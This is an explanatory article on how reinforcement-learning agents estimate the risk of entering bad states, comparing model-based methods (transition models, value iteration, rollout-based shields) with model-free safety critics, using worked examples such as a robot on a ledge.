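# Model-based and model-free estimates of risk in reinforcement learning

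## What a risk estimate is, and what a model adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game players and control systems. In many of these settings, the agent should avoid certain outcomes, such as a walking robot falling or a car hitting something, almost regardless of what it could gain. To do so, it needs an estimate of how likely such an outcome is, or of how much harm to expect. A model-based method derives this estimate from a model, a description of how the world responds to actions, which the agent has learned or its designers have supplied. A model-free method learns the estimate directly from experience, without building a model.

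These terms are standard, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines most of them. A state is the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed. An action is something the agent can do in a given state. After each action, the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and it may involve chance. A bad state is one the agent should never enter, such as a fall or a collision.

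The return is the total reward of a run, often discounted so that a reward k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no fixed end, but it also gives less weight to distant dangers. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 100 that lies 200 steps ahead counts as only about 13.

The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state onward if the agent follows its policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the average return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts reward, which measures how good things are right now, with value, which measures how good they are in the long run. Many learning algorithms consist mostly of methods for estimating values accurately.

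Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. On the short route, it receives a reward of 10 if it crosses safely, but it falls on 2% of crossings and receives −100 instead. The average return is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. The long route gives a return of 7.8 every time. An agent that considers only the average return has no reason to prefer either route, but nearly any owner of the robot would prefer the long one.

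### What each kind of agent stores

A transition model gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, usually written p(s′|s,a). Leaving rewards aside, Murphy's formula for the probability of an entire run multiplies the probability of the initial state by two probabilities for every step, the probability that the policy picks that action and the probability that the environment then moves to that next state. The agent already has its own policy, so the model only needs to supply the transition probabilities, which depend on the environment.

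A model can be a list of probabilities or a simulator that returns one possible next state each time the agent queries it. The agent can chain these states into a rollout, a sequence of future states sampled from the model. A neural network model is commonly called a world model, and it often works on compressed observations instead of raw camera images.

An agent with a model computes a value by averaging over everything that could happen next. For the short route, it weights the two outcomes by their probabilities, 0.98 and 0.02, and gets 7.8. It can do this without taking the route again.

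A model-free agent keeps no transition probabilities. In one common version it keeps the value estimate itself and corrects it after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the state that actually followed, and η is a small step size. The correction is an example of bootstrapping because it uses the current estimate for the next state instead of waiting for the run to finish. On the short route the run ends after the crossing, so V(s′) is zero. If safe crossings have brought the estimate to 10 and η is 0.1, one fall moves it to 10 + 0.1 × (−100 − 10) = −1, and the safe crossings that follow slowly raise it again. If η shrinks on a suitable schedule, the estimate eventually settles at 7.8. The model-based agent calculated the same figure, but the model-free agent reaches it without ever storing the 0.02 probability of a fall.

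The distinction concerns what an agent stores and computes. Murphy classifies popular methods by the function each one learns: Q-learning learns Q(s,a), REINFORCE learns the policy directly, and model-based methods learn p(s′|s,a). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* likewise lists the model as an optional component of the problem, alongside the policy, the reward and the value function. Many systems combine model-based and model-free methods, for example by training a value function on rollouts from a learned model as though they were real experience. Such a system counts as model-based because its estimates depend on the learned transitions.

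An agent's objective does not depend on whether it has a model. A model-based agent that maximises average return stores the 0.02 figure but is still indifferent between the two routes, because the figure affects its choice only through the average. A model-free agent can learn to avoid the short route if its designers train it on a separate danger signal. A transition model also doesn't specify which states are bad, so someone has to label them or write a rule that does. A model-free learner needs the same labels.

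### Three quantities that go by the name of risk

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that papers on safe reinforcement learning often solve different problems. Readers can easily mistake a difference over what to measure for one over how to measure it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) classifies risk criteria, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows how the common formulations relate mathematically. Three quantities matter most for comparing agents with and without models.

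**Reach probability** is the probability that a policy, started in a given state, enters a bad state, either at any time or within a stated number of steps. In terms of Murphy's formula, it is the total probability of all runs that contain a bad state. It depends on the policy, so a robot that runs along an icy path has a different reach probability from one that creeps along it. A designer may require the reach probability to stay below some small limit, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists as a chance constraint, or may require that the system never leave a safe set. The book also distinguishes safety during training from safety afterwards. A robot can fall a thousand times while learning a policy that almost never falls, and whether that is acceptable depends on what a fall does to the robot and to people nearby.

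**Expected cost** is the average total of a penalty signal kept separate from reward. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected cost under a budget. If a fall costs 100 and ends the run, the expected cost of the short route is the reach probability times 100, which is 2.

Expected cost and the probability of a violation can differ when an agent can incur a cost more than once in a run. Suppose a delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends too close to a person. Under one policy, it comes too close for one step in every run. Under another, it keeps clear in 98% of runs and comes too close for fifty steps in the other 2%. Both policies have an expected cost of 1, but the chance of coming too close at least once is 100% under the first and 2% under the second. Experimenters sometimes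 track both numbers for this reason. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) trains an agent to move about a small grid and plots cost, the probability of reaching the goal and the probability of a violation in three separate panels.

A budget on expected cost also guarantees less than it may seem to. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adopts the CMDP definition, states that the limit applies to the average and does not guarantee that each run stays under it. Computing the average exactly would take infinitely many runs, so the experiments use the mean over a finite number of evaluation runs. The paper's safety theorem adds another probability, which readers could easily confuse with risk. With probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of the learning process, every policy the method selects meets the average-cost limit.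 This probability does not measure how often the robot crashes.

**The tail average**, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average return over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. Researchers also apply it to costs, where the worst outcomes are the highest. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) replaces the usual limit on average cost with a limit on CVaR, on the grounds that an average does not account for the tail. Notation varies between papers. The navigation paper's level α refers to the worst 1 − α of episodes, while *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) writes ε for the worst fraction itself, so α = 0.95 and ε = 0.05 refer to the same tail.

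For the short route, the worst 5% of crossings consist of the 2% that end in a fall and another 3% that go fine. Their average return is (0.02 × (−100) + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = −34. (*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* gives two formulas, an average over all outcomes beyond a cut-off and an integral over quantiles. They agree when outcomes vary smoothly. On the short route 98% of the probability sits on a single value, and only the integral gives −34.)

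| Quantity | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Reach probability | 0.02 | 0 |
| Expected cost, at 100 per fall | 2 | 0 |
| Average return over the worst 5% of runs | −34 | 7.8 |

All three risk measures favour the long route here, but they respond to different changes. If the cost of a fall doubles, the reach probability stays at 0.02, the expected cost rises to 4, and the tail average drops to −74. The tail average also depends heavily on the fraction of runs chosen. At the original cost, it is −100 over the worst 2% of runs and 5.6 over the worst half. *SteinGate* (2026) allows other measures by passing each run's total cost through a function h before averaging. A designer can choose an h that gives extra weight to very costly runs, or one that turns accumulated cost into a bounded risk of failure.

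Discounting complicates all of these, because a discounted risk differs slightly from the risk the designer cares about. To handle this, the navigation paper limits the undiscounted total cost of an episode and uses a discounted version only inside the learned cost estimate, as a stand-in that helps training.

### A danger several steps away

On the short route the danger is one step away, and one number describes it completely. Many accidents take longer to develop. For example, a robot on a ledge might fall only after three slips in a row. In state 0 it has not slipped yet, in state 1 it has just slipped once, and in state 2 it has slipped twice in a row. In each state, the robot slips on the next step with probability 0.1. A slip moves it from state 0 to state 1, from state 1 to state 2, or from state 2 over the edge. Any step without a slip ends the run safely.

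The robot has no decision to make on the ledge, so the only task is to predict the probability of a fall from each of states 0, 1 and 2. Slips are common, but falls are rare. A fall from state 0 takes at least three steps, so a risk estimate that covers only the next two steps from there will be zero.

### Competing ways to get the estimate

To get such numbers, researchers can learn the transition model and compute the reach probability from it. On the ledge, that means recording how often slips happen and where they lead, then calculating the chance of three in a row. Researchers can also skip the model and train a safety critic, a learned function that outputs the reach probability, or a discounted version of it, for a state and action. In much of the safe reinforcement learning literature, the agent instead maximizes reward subject to a limit on expected cost. Some methods learn the whole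 distribution of returns, from which a designer can compute the tail average or any other summary.

An agent that learns only expected values can still estimate the probability of a dangerous event, because that probability is the expected value of a signal that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. This undercuts a common argument for using a model, which is that model-free agents learn only expected values and so miss the risk. The argument's premise is true of ordinary value learning, but not of model-free methods that learn the full distribution of returns. Any advantage models have in estimating risk must lie in how much experience a rare danger requires, which errors each method is prone to, how it handles dangers the agent has never met, or how much of an old estimate remains valid when the policy changes.

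## Computing the probability of a bad state from a model

A robot with an accurate transition model can work out its chance of falling off the ledge in three multiplications. It first needs the transition probabilities, and the simplest way to estimate them is to count. For each state and action, the agent records how often it took the action there and which state followed. Its estimate for a next state is the share of those occasions that led to it:

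P̂(s′|s,a) = (times action a led from s to s′) / (times the agent took a in s)

If the robot has taken 1,000 steps from state 0 and slipped on 98 of them, it estimates the slip probability there at 0.098. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this estimate in worlds small enough for the agent to keep a separate count for every state and action.

### Solving for the reach probability

Suppose the counts have settled on the correct value of 0.1. For a fixed policy, write x(s) for the reach probability from state s, and P(s′|s) for the probability of moving from s to s′ under that policy. Three rules determine x:

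- x(s) = 1 if s is a bad state.
- x(s) = 0 if no sequence of possible steps leads from s to a bad state.
- Otherwise, x(s) = Σ P(s′|s) x(s′), the average of x over the next states.

On the ledge, a slip from state 2 causes a fall and any other step ends the run safely, so x(2) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Then x(1) = 0.1 × x(2) = 0.01, and x(0) = 0.1 × x(1) = 0.001. The robot can estimate x(0) even if it has never slipped three times in a row, as long as it has seen where a slip leads from each of the three states.

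The second rule matters for states that the agent never leaves. A parked robot's next state is always its current one, so the averaging rule would become x = x, which is true for any number. Once the agent sets x to 0 for all such states, the equations have exactly one solution. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates this standard theorem.

The ledge is an easy case because no state leads back to an earlier one. Suppose instead that a step without a slip takes the robot off the ledge only half the time, and otherwise puts it back in state 0. Now x(0) = 0.1 × x(1) + 0.45 × x(0), and the equations for x(1) and x(2) also gain the term 0.45 × x(0). The agent has to solve all three together, which gives x(0) ≈ 0.002, about twice the original risk. The equations are linear, so standard software can solve them.

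With many states, it is often easier to approach the solution by repeated sweeps, a method called value iteration. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a version with built-in error bounds. It starts with 1 for the bad states and 0 everywhere else, then replaces each remaining value with the average over next states, again and again. The values rise towards the answer from below. A second set of values starts at 1 everywhere except in the safe end states and falls towards the answer from above, so the true probability always lies between the two. On the original ledge they meet after three sweeps:

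| Sweeps | From state 0 | From state 1 | From state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

After n sweeps, the lower values are the probabilities of reaching a bad state within n steps. If only the next 30 steps matter, the agent can stop after 30 sweeps.

The calculation requires a state that includes everything the danger depends on. The robot's position on the ledge would not be enough, because a fall also depends on how many times in a row it has just slipped. Goodall and Belardinelli handle such cases by attaching a small automaton that acts as a counter to the state. One of their rules for the Atari game *Seaquest* requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and its automaton has about 30 states. Adding an automaton multiplies the number of states in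 the calculation, but it doesn't add to what the agent must learn, because the designer writes the automaton and already knows its transitions.

### The safest policy and the expected cost

The same model also gives the lowest risk that any policy could achieve. The agent replaces the average under its current policy with the smallest average over the available actions:

x_min(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) x_min(s′)

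Suppose that after a slip the robot can hold a rail, which lowers the chance of the next slip to 0.05. If it always does so, the risk is 0.05 from state 2, 0.0025 from state 1, and 0.00025 from state 0, a quarter of the risk without the rail. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) recalls the classical results that a policy with one fixed action per state is enough to reach the optimum, and that a linear program finds the minimum and maximum risk in time polynomial in the size of the model. If the maximum, which is the risk under the worst policy, is below the designer's limit, nobody needs to check the agent's actions.

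Equations for the minimum probability can have more than one solution, a problem that doesn't arise with a fixed policy. If the robot in state 2 could also stand still forever, and had no rail, its equation would be x = min(x, 0.1), which every number from 0 to 0.1 satisfies. The right answer is 0, since a robot that never moves never falls. In general the true value is the least solution, as *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) notes, and sweeps that start from 0 find it. Sweeps from above would stop at 0.1, so the two-sided method needs a model without such places to wait, or some preparation to deal with them.

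The safest policy may never complete a task, such as one that keeps a delivery robot in its dock, but it is still useful as a reference point and a fallback.

Expected cost needs only a small change to the equations. If c(s,s′) is the cost of moving from s to s′, the expected total C satisfies

C(s) = Σ P(s′|s) [c(s,s′) + C(s′)]

with C = 0 wherever the run has ended. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) defines both quantities on the same model, and *Faster Algorithms for Quantitative Analysis of Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that a similar system of linear equations gives discounted sums. Suppose each slip costs 1 in wear and a fall costs a further 100. Then C(2) = 0.1 × 101 = 10.1, C(1) = 0.1 × (1 + 10.1) = 1.11, and C(0) = 0.1 × (1 + 1.11) = 0.211. Of that last figure, 0.1 comes from falls and 0.111 from slips. If the owner later decides that a fall costs 1,000,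 the robot can recompute the total without taking another step.

### Blocking actions that are too risky

A shield compares the estimated risk of a proposed action with a limit and replaces the action if the risk is too high. The earliest shields allowed no risk, and such designs are still used. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) proposes one that checks every state the agent could reach over the next N steps. If the agent's policy could lead outside the safe set, the shield uses the model to look for a replacement that is safe and still good for the task. This kind of check requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. It would keep the robot off the ledge altogether, since three slips in a row are always possible.

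A designer who can accept a small risk needs the probabilities, and the shield becomes harder to build. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) points out that a common type of shield, which blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available, doesn't guarantee any limit on the overall risk, because small permitted risks add up. If a shield allows an extra risk of 0.001 at every step, a policy that takes this extra risk every time can accumulate a risk of nearly 0.1 over a hundred steps.

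They also prove that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit without interfering with some policy that already meets it. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms. In each room, the agent can take a safe action or a dangerous one that leads straight to the bad state, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms has a total risk of exactly 0.5, which is acceptable, while a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 1. When the agent proposes the dangerous action in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. To keep the risk within the limit, the shield must block the dangerous action in at least one room, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes it only in that room.

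Heck and colleagues therefore study compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about branches it can't observe, and in their tests it allowed the same actions as a zero-risk shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weak. They also construct safe shields that are much more permissive than pessimistic ones, although building them can require a large log of past situations and actions.

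Goodall and Belardinelli divide the total limit into a budget for each step. Their agent has two policies, a task policy that pursues reward and a backup policy trained to minimise the reach probability. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking that action once and then following the backup policy. If the estimate is under the step's budget, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action.

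The per-step budgets must add up to no more than the total limit, so they can become very small. In one of the paper's grid worlds, splitting a total limit of 0.05 evenly over 400 steps leaves 0.000125 per step. The paper calls an even split typically too conservative, and suggests deducting only the chance of a violation on the next step and carrying the rest of the budget forward. In the two rooms, any such budget would block both dangerous actions, because the risk of taking one inside either room is 1.

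Their theorem is that the total risk then stays below the limit, provided the backup policy alone would meet that limit from every starting state. But the proof omits the backup policy's own risk at the start. If the shield rejects the task policy's first few proposals, the agent faces that risk before it uses any of the step budgets. The omitted risk can be almost as large as the limit, so the argument shows only that the total is at most twice the limit. The difference is negligible if the backup policy is nearly risk-free at the start.

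### Worlds too large to list

A robot with a camera can't keep a count for every possible image, so the usual solution is a world model. The deep-learning version of RECREG uses the one from DreamerV3, a general-purpose model-based learning system. One network compresses each image, a second keeps a running summary of the past, and a third predicts the next compressed image from that summary. Other outputs predict the reward and whether the run ends, and Goodall and Belardinelli add one that predicts whether a safety violation has occurred.

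The DreamerV3 model works here as a simulator, not as a list of probabilities. It can't supply the terms of the reach-probability equations, so the shield estimates the answer from rollouts:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. Starting from the current compressed state, the world model generates 512 rollouts that begin with this action and then follow the backup policy for 30 or 50 steps.
3. The shield calculates the share of rollouts that contain a predicted violation.
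4. If the share is above 0.01, the agent takes the backup policy's action instead.

The amount of computation and the accuracy of the result both depend on the number and length of the rollouts, not on the number of possible images.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the same two researchers, describes an earlier shield whose rollouts follow the task policy throughout, so they estimate the risk of carrying on as planned. The newer shield estimates the risk of taking one action and then switching to the backup policy. If a car is approaching a red light at speed, the first risk is high, but the second is very low as long as the car can still brake. The earlier shield may therefore intervene well before the light, while the newer one can wait until the car has barely enough room to stop. The newer shield interferes less, but it relies more heavily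 on the backup policy and on the model's predictions of what that policy would do.

Rollouts also have limited length, so a danger that takes 60 steps to develop won't appear in a 30-step rollout, just as a two-step estimate misses the fall from state 0. To cover what comes after the rollout, the shield in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) can add a safety critic's estimate at the last state. It then combines both approaches, using a model for the near future and a learned value for the rest.

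A single world model doesn't show which of its predictions rest on too little data. Designers can address this with an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same experience from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the agent has plenty of data and differ where the data do little to constrain them. If five models put the risk of an action at 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.09, the average is 0.024, but the spread is more informative because it shows that the agent hasn't seen enough to judge. A cautious shield can use the highest figure or apply a wider margin. Comparing the models also separates uncertainty about the model from chance in the world. The robot's slip probability remains 0.1 however much it learns, whereas disagreement among the models should shrink with experience. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since models trained on the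 same data can make the same mistake.

### How accurate the model must be

Even exact equations give the wrong risk if the transition probabilities are wrong. Goodall and Belardinelli bound the resulting error in terms of the model's error at a single step. They measure the single-step error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probability of any set of next states under the model and its true probability. If this distance is at most α for every state and action, the estimated chance of reaching a bad state within H steps is off by at most H × α.

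The real run and the modelled run can be paired so that, at each step, they separate with probability at most α. Over H steps, they therefore separate with probability at most H × α. If they stay together, both reach the bad state or neither does, so their probabilities of reaching it differ by at most H × α.

For a horizon of 30 steps and a tolerance of 0.01, the error per step must therefore be no more than 0.01/30, or about 0.00033. The error in the 30-step risk can come very close to the bound of 0.01. Suppose every step carries a 1 in 3,000 chance of a fall and the model assigns it zero probability. The 30-step risk computed from the model is then 0, while the true risk is 0.00995.

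In other situations the bound is far too pessimistic. If the ledge robot's model has a slip probability of 0.11 instead of 0.1, the error per step is 0.01 and the bound allows an error of 0.03 over three steps. The actual estimate from state 0 is 0.00133 instead of 0.001, an error of 0.00033. That estimate is still a third higher than the true risk, however, and an error bound of 0.03 gives almost no information about a risk of 0.001. The linear bound is most useful when the designer's limit is well above the tolerance.

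From this bound, Goodall and Belardinelli derive how much experience is enough. Their theorem states that the shield meets its step budget with probability at least 1 − 2δ if the agent has visited every pair of state and action at least

O((H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ))

times. Here ε′ is the tolerance, which must be smaller than the step budget, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the O hides a constant factor. With a horizon of 30 and a tolerance of 0.01, the first factor alone is 9 million. In a world of 100 states, that makes 900 million visits to each pair, before the logarithm and the constant.

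This number is sufficient, but an agent could have an accurate model much sooner. The factor |S|, for example, allows for actions that might lead to any state, whereas a step on the ledge has only two outcomes. Even so, estimating a single slip probability of 0.1 with the required accuracy, a standard error of 0.00033, takes about 810,000 steps.

The theorem's other requirements are harder to meet than a large count. The world must be finite, and the agent must be able to tell exactly which state it is in. The agent must also have tried every state-action pair, including risky actions in dangerous states, as often as any other before the guarantee applies. For a robot that breaks when it falls, most of that risky experience would have to come from a simulator.

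Another assumption is that if an action's eventual risk reaches the step budget, its risk within the horizon of H steps does too. The paper gives the example of a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance and will hit the obstacle within a bounded time. A small, persistent hazard breaks this assumption. If each step carries a 0.0002 chance of an accident that even the backup policy can't prevent, the risk is 0.006 over 30 steps, which is below a limit of 0.01, but 0.18 over 1,000 steps.

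### How many rollouts are enough

A shield that samples rollouts has a further source of error, because even with a perfect model the share of bad rollouts varies by chance. If the true risk of an action is 0.01, about five of 512 rollouts will be bad on average. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 512), or about 0.0044, which is nearly half of the true risk. The estimate exceeds a limit of 0.01 only if at least six rollouts are bad. The shield therefore allows an action with a true risk of 0.02, twice the limit, in about 6% of checks.

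The paper's general bound requires (2/ε′²) × ln(2/δ) rollouts to keep the sampling error within half the tolerance ε′ with probability 1 − δ. The paper's deep-learning version sets both ε′ and δ to 0.01, which gives about 106,000 rollouts, roughly 200 times the 512 it uses. For rare events, the formula gives more rollouts than necessary because it covers any true probability between 0 and 1, and estimates vary most near 0.5. If the true risk is known to be near 0.01, a normal approximation gives about 2,600 rollouts for the same accuracy, which is still about five times 512.

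The deep-learning version departs from the theory in other ways. The proof requires the shield to subtract the tolerance from the step budget and allow an action only if its estimated risk is below the difference. The 2023 shield does this, but the published algorithm for the newer shield compares the estimate with the full budget. With the tolerance and step budget both set at 0.01, subtracting would leave a threshold of zero, and a single bad rollout would block the action. The step budgets also don't add up to a meaningful total, since 0.01 per step over 1,000 steps sums to 10. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing the step budget freely gives up the formal guarantee, so the case for the deep-learning version rests on how the agent performs in experiments.

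The proof for sampled rollouts also has a smaller problem. It allots half the tolerance to sampling error, but the model's error can exceed the other half. In a one-step example, a model that is wrong by ε′ about the probability of an immediate fall gives a risk that is wrong by the full ε′. Halving the permitted error per step, to about 0.00017 for a horizon of 30, fixes the proof but quadruples the required visits.

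A designer can reduce sampling error by running more rollouts, which takes computing time but no real experience. In the paper's small version of *Pac-Man*, which has 8,124 states, the agent runs at about 2,600 steps per second without a model check at each step, about 250 when it solves the equations exactly at each step, and about 27 when it draws 10,000 rollouts at each step. More rollouts bring the estimate closer to the risk in the model, so if the model is wrong, the estimate converges on the wrong value.

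## Learning the probability of a bad state directly

An agent can also learn its reach probability from experience, without transition probabilities or rollouts. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) showed in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* that this requires only a second signal alongside the reward, equal to 1 when the agent enters a bad state and 0 at every other step. Because the run ends at the bad state and the signal isn't discounted, the signal's expected total equals the reach probability.

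The total over a run is 1 if the run reaches a bad state, because the run ends there and the signal can't occur twice. Otherwise, the total is 0. If the probability of reaching a bad state is p, the expected total is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Any algorithm that learns expected totals can therefore learn this probability.

If runs continued after a fall, a run with three falls would total 3, and the average would be the expected number of falls rather than the probability of a fall. With discounting, a late fall would count for less than 1.

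### Keeping risk apart from reward

A simpler design is to give the agent a large negative reward for entering a bad state. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer then doesn't know how large the remaining risk is. With a penalty of 100 for a fall, the short and long routes have the same average return, although only the short one carries a risk. To meet a limit on risk, the designer would have to guess a penalty, train the agent and count its accidents. Geibel and Wysotzki also think it is inappropriate to measure an explosion at a chemical plant in the same units as the plant's yield when lives are at stake.

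Their algorithm keeps one estimate for reward and one for risk, and chooses the action with the highest value of ξ × (expected return) − (risk). It adjusts the weight ξ as follows:

1. Start with ξ at zero, so that the agent learns the policy with the lowest risk. If even this policy exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it.
2. Raise ξ slightly and continue learning until the policy settles.
3. Repeat until the risk exceeds the limit in one of the states that matter, and keep the last policy that met it.

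Without the penalty, the short route has an average return of 9.8 and a risk of 0.02, while the long route has a return of 7.8 and no risk. The agent switches to the short route when ξ rises above 0.01. When reward and risk have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ. The switch therefore corresponds to a penalty of 100, at which the two routes tie. The algorithm in effect searches for the right penalty and uses the separate risk estimate to determine when to stop.

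The search can miss the best policy. If the limit on risk is 0.01, the agent could toss a coin to choose between the routes, which would give a risk of exactly 0.01 and an average return of 8.8. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only policies with one fixed action per state, so their algorithm would stay on the long route. They call the algorithm a heuristic for reasons like this.

They first tested it on a grid of 36 squares, with 11 bad squares along two edges and two goals, one of them close to the bad squares. Each move went in an unintended direction with probability 0.21, and the risk limit was 0.13. A policy trained only for reward exceeded the limit in two of the 25 squares that were not bad. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that met the limit in all 25. This policy still headed for the riskier goal from some squares where the lowest-risk policy avoided it.

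The second test was a tank that feeds a distillation column. Liquid flows in at random over 16 steps, and the agent sets the outflow, which should stay close to 0.8. A state is bad if the tank level is outside the range 0.25 to 0.75. Geibel and Wysotzki compared their agent with a method that Pu Li and colleagues published in 2002, which requires the tank's equations and a Gaussian distribution for the inflow. The table shows the squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower figures are better.

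| Method | Risk limit 20% | Risk limit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The agent that observes the tank level gets the best results, but it has information that a fixed schedule doesn't use, whether or not the schedule's designer had a model. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one is better at the looser limit and worse at the tighter one. The learner roughly matched a specialised method without using that method's equations. However, it learned from simulated experience, so the experimenters still needed a model of the tank even though the agent didn't.

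The tank also shows why the danger needs a signal separate from the reward, which didn't distinguish runs that ended in an overflow from runs that didn't. A policy that always sets the outflow to 0.8 gets the best possible return in every run, so its return never varies, but the tank may still overflow or run low. For comparison, Geibel and Wysotzki tried an algorithm that penalises variation in the return. It chose this policy at every setting of its risk parameter.

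### The safety-critic update

A safety critic learns q(s,a), the reach probability if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. This probability satisfies the same averaging rule that a model-based agent solves. Unless s is already bad,

q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) q(s′,a′)

where a′ is the policy's action in s′. (If the policy involves chance, the formula also averages over a′.)

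A model-free agent doesn't know P, so it uses the one next state it has just observed. Over many visits, each next state occurs in proportion to its probability, and the average of these samples approaches the sum. Let c be 1 if s is a bad state and 0 otherwise. After each step, the agent computes a target

y = c + (1 − c) γ q(s′,a′)

and moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

q(s,a) ← q(s,a) + η[y − q(s,a)]

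The factor 1 − c stops the count at the first bad state. The discount factor γ applies only to risk and can differ from the one for reward. With γ = 1, q is the probability of reaching a bad state.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) applied this update to robots, with a critic adapted from an earlier method, SQRL. The critic is a neural network, so each update adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between q(s,a) and y. Its last layer keeps the output between 0 and 1. The method trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher estimate to guard against underestimating risk. Later conservative critics take this precaution further.

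The critic serves as a shield. When its estimate is above a threshold, a recovery policy takes over from the task policy. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with low estimates. Before the agent attempts the task, the critic trains on recordings of accidents that the researchers caused on purpose, mostly by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. For a surgical research robot, they recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of them in a bad state.

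Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks and on the surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles that it saw only through a camera. The method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and about 3 times on the robot, though the robot result comes from only three training runs per method.

Most of the rival methods used the same critic but added its estimate to the training objective instead of using it to replace actions. The results therefore suggest that replacing actions is the better use of a critic, but they don't compare critics with models. In a simulated task where the robot had to pull out one block without toppling others, the method worked much better when the recovery policy planned its actions with a learned model. The researchers suggest that planning made up for errors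 in the critic. On the real robot, the recovery policy was not active at any of the violations in their breakdown, so the critic had rated the preceding actions as safe enough.

### How information about a fall spreads

The ledge example, in which the robot falls after three slips in a row, shows how the critic's update handles rare events. The robot has no choice of action, so one estimate per state is enough. Suppose all estimates start at zero, the step size η is 0.5, and there is no discounting. For simplicity, the robot moves a state's estimate towards 1 when the next step is a fall, towards 0 when it is safe, and otherwise towards the estimate for the next state.

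| Event | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First fall | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Next run that reaches state 2, then ends safely | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Next run that reaches state 1, then ends safely | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| True probability | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The first fall changes only the estimate for state 2. The robot updated its estimates for states 0 and 1 earlier in that run, when the estimates for the states after them were still zero. It must reach state 2 again before the estimate for state 1 changes, and then state 1 again before the estimate for state 0 changes. On average, the first fall takes 1,000 runs, the return to state 2 another 100, and the return to state 1 another 10.

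When the information finally reaches state 0, the estimate there is 125 times the true probability of 0.001. Each safe step from state 0 then halves the estimate, so seven in a row take it slightly below the true value. Further safe steps bring it closer to zero until another slip raises it. Over a very long time the estimates average out to the true probabilities, but at any particular moment the estimate for state 0 is likely to be badly wrong.

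A smaller step size reduces the noise. With η at 0.5, the estimate for state 2 varies around its true value of 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.17. With η at 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.02, but a first fall moves the estimate only from 0 to 0.01. If η shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of visits so far, the estimate for state 2 is the share of visits that ended in a fall. A model-based agent would store this share as a transition probability, so the two methods are the same for a danger one step away.

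The agent could also use the Monte Carlo method, which skips bootstrapping. It would wait for the run to end, then move the estimate for every state it visited towards 1 or 0. The first fall would immediately raise all three estimates to 0.5, but the estimate for state 0 would then be 500 times too high.

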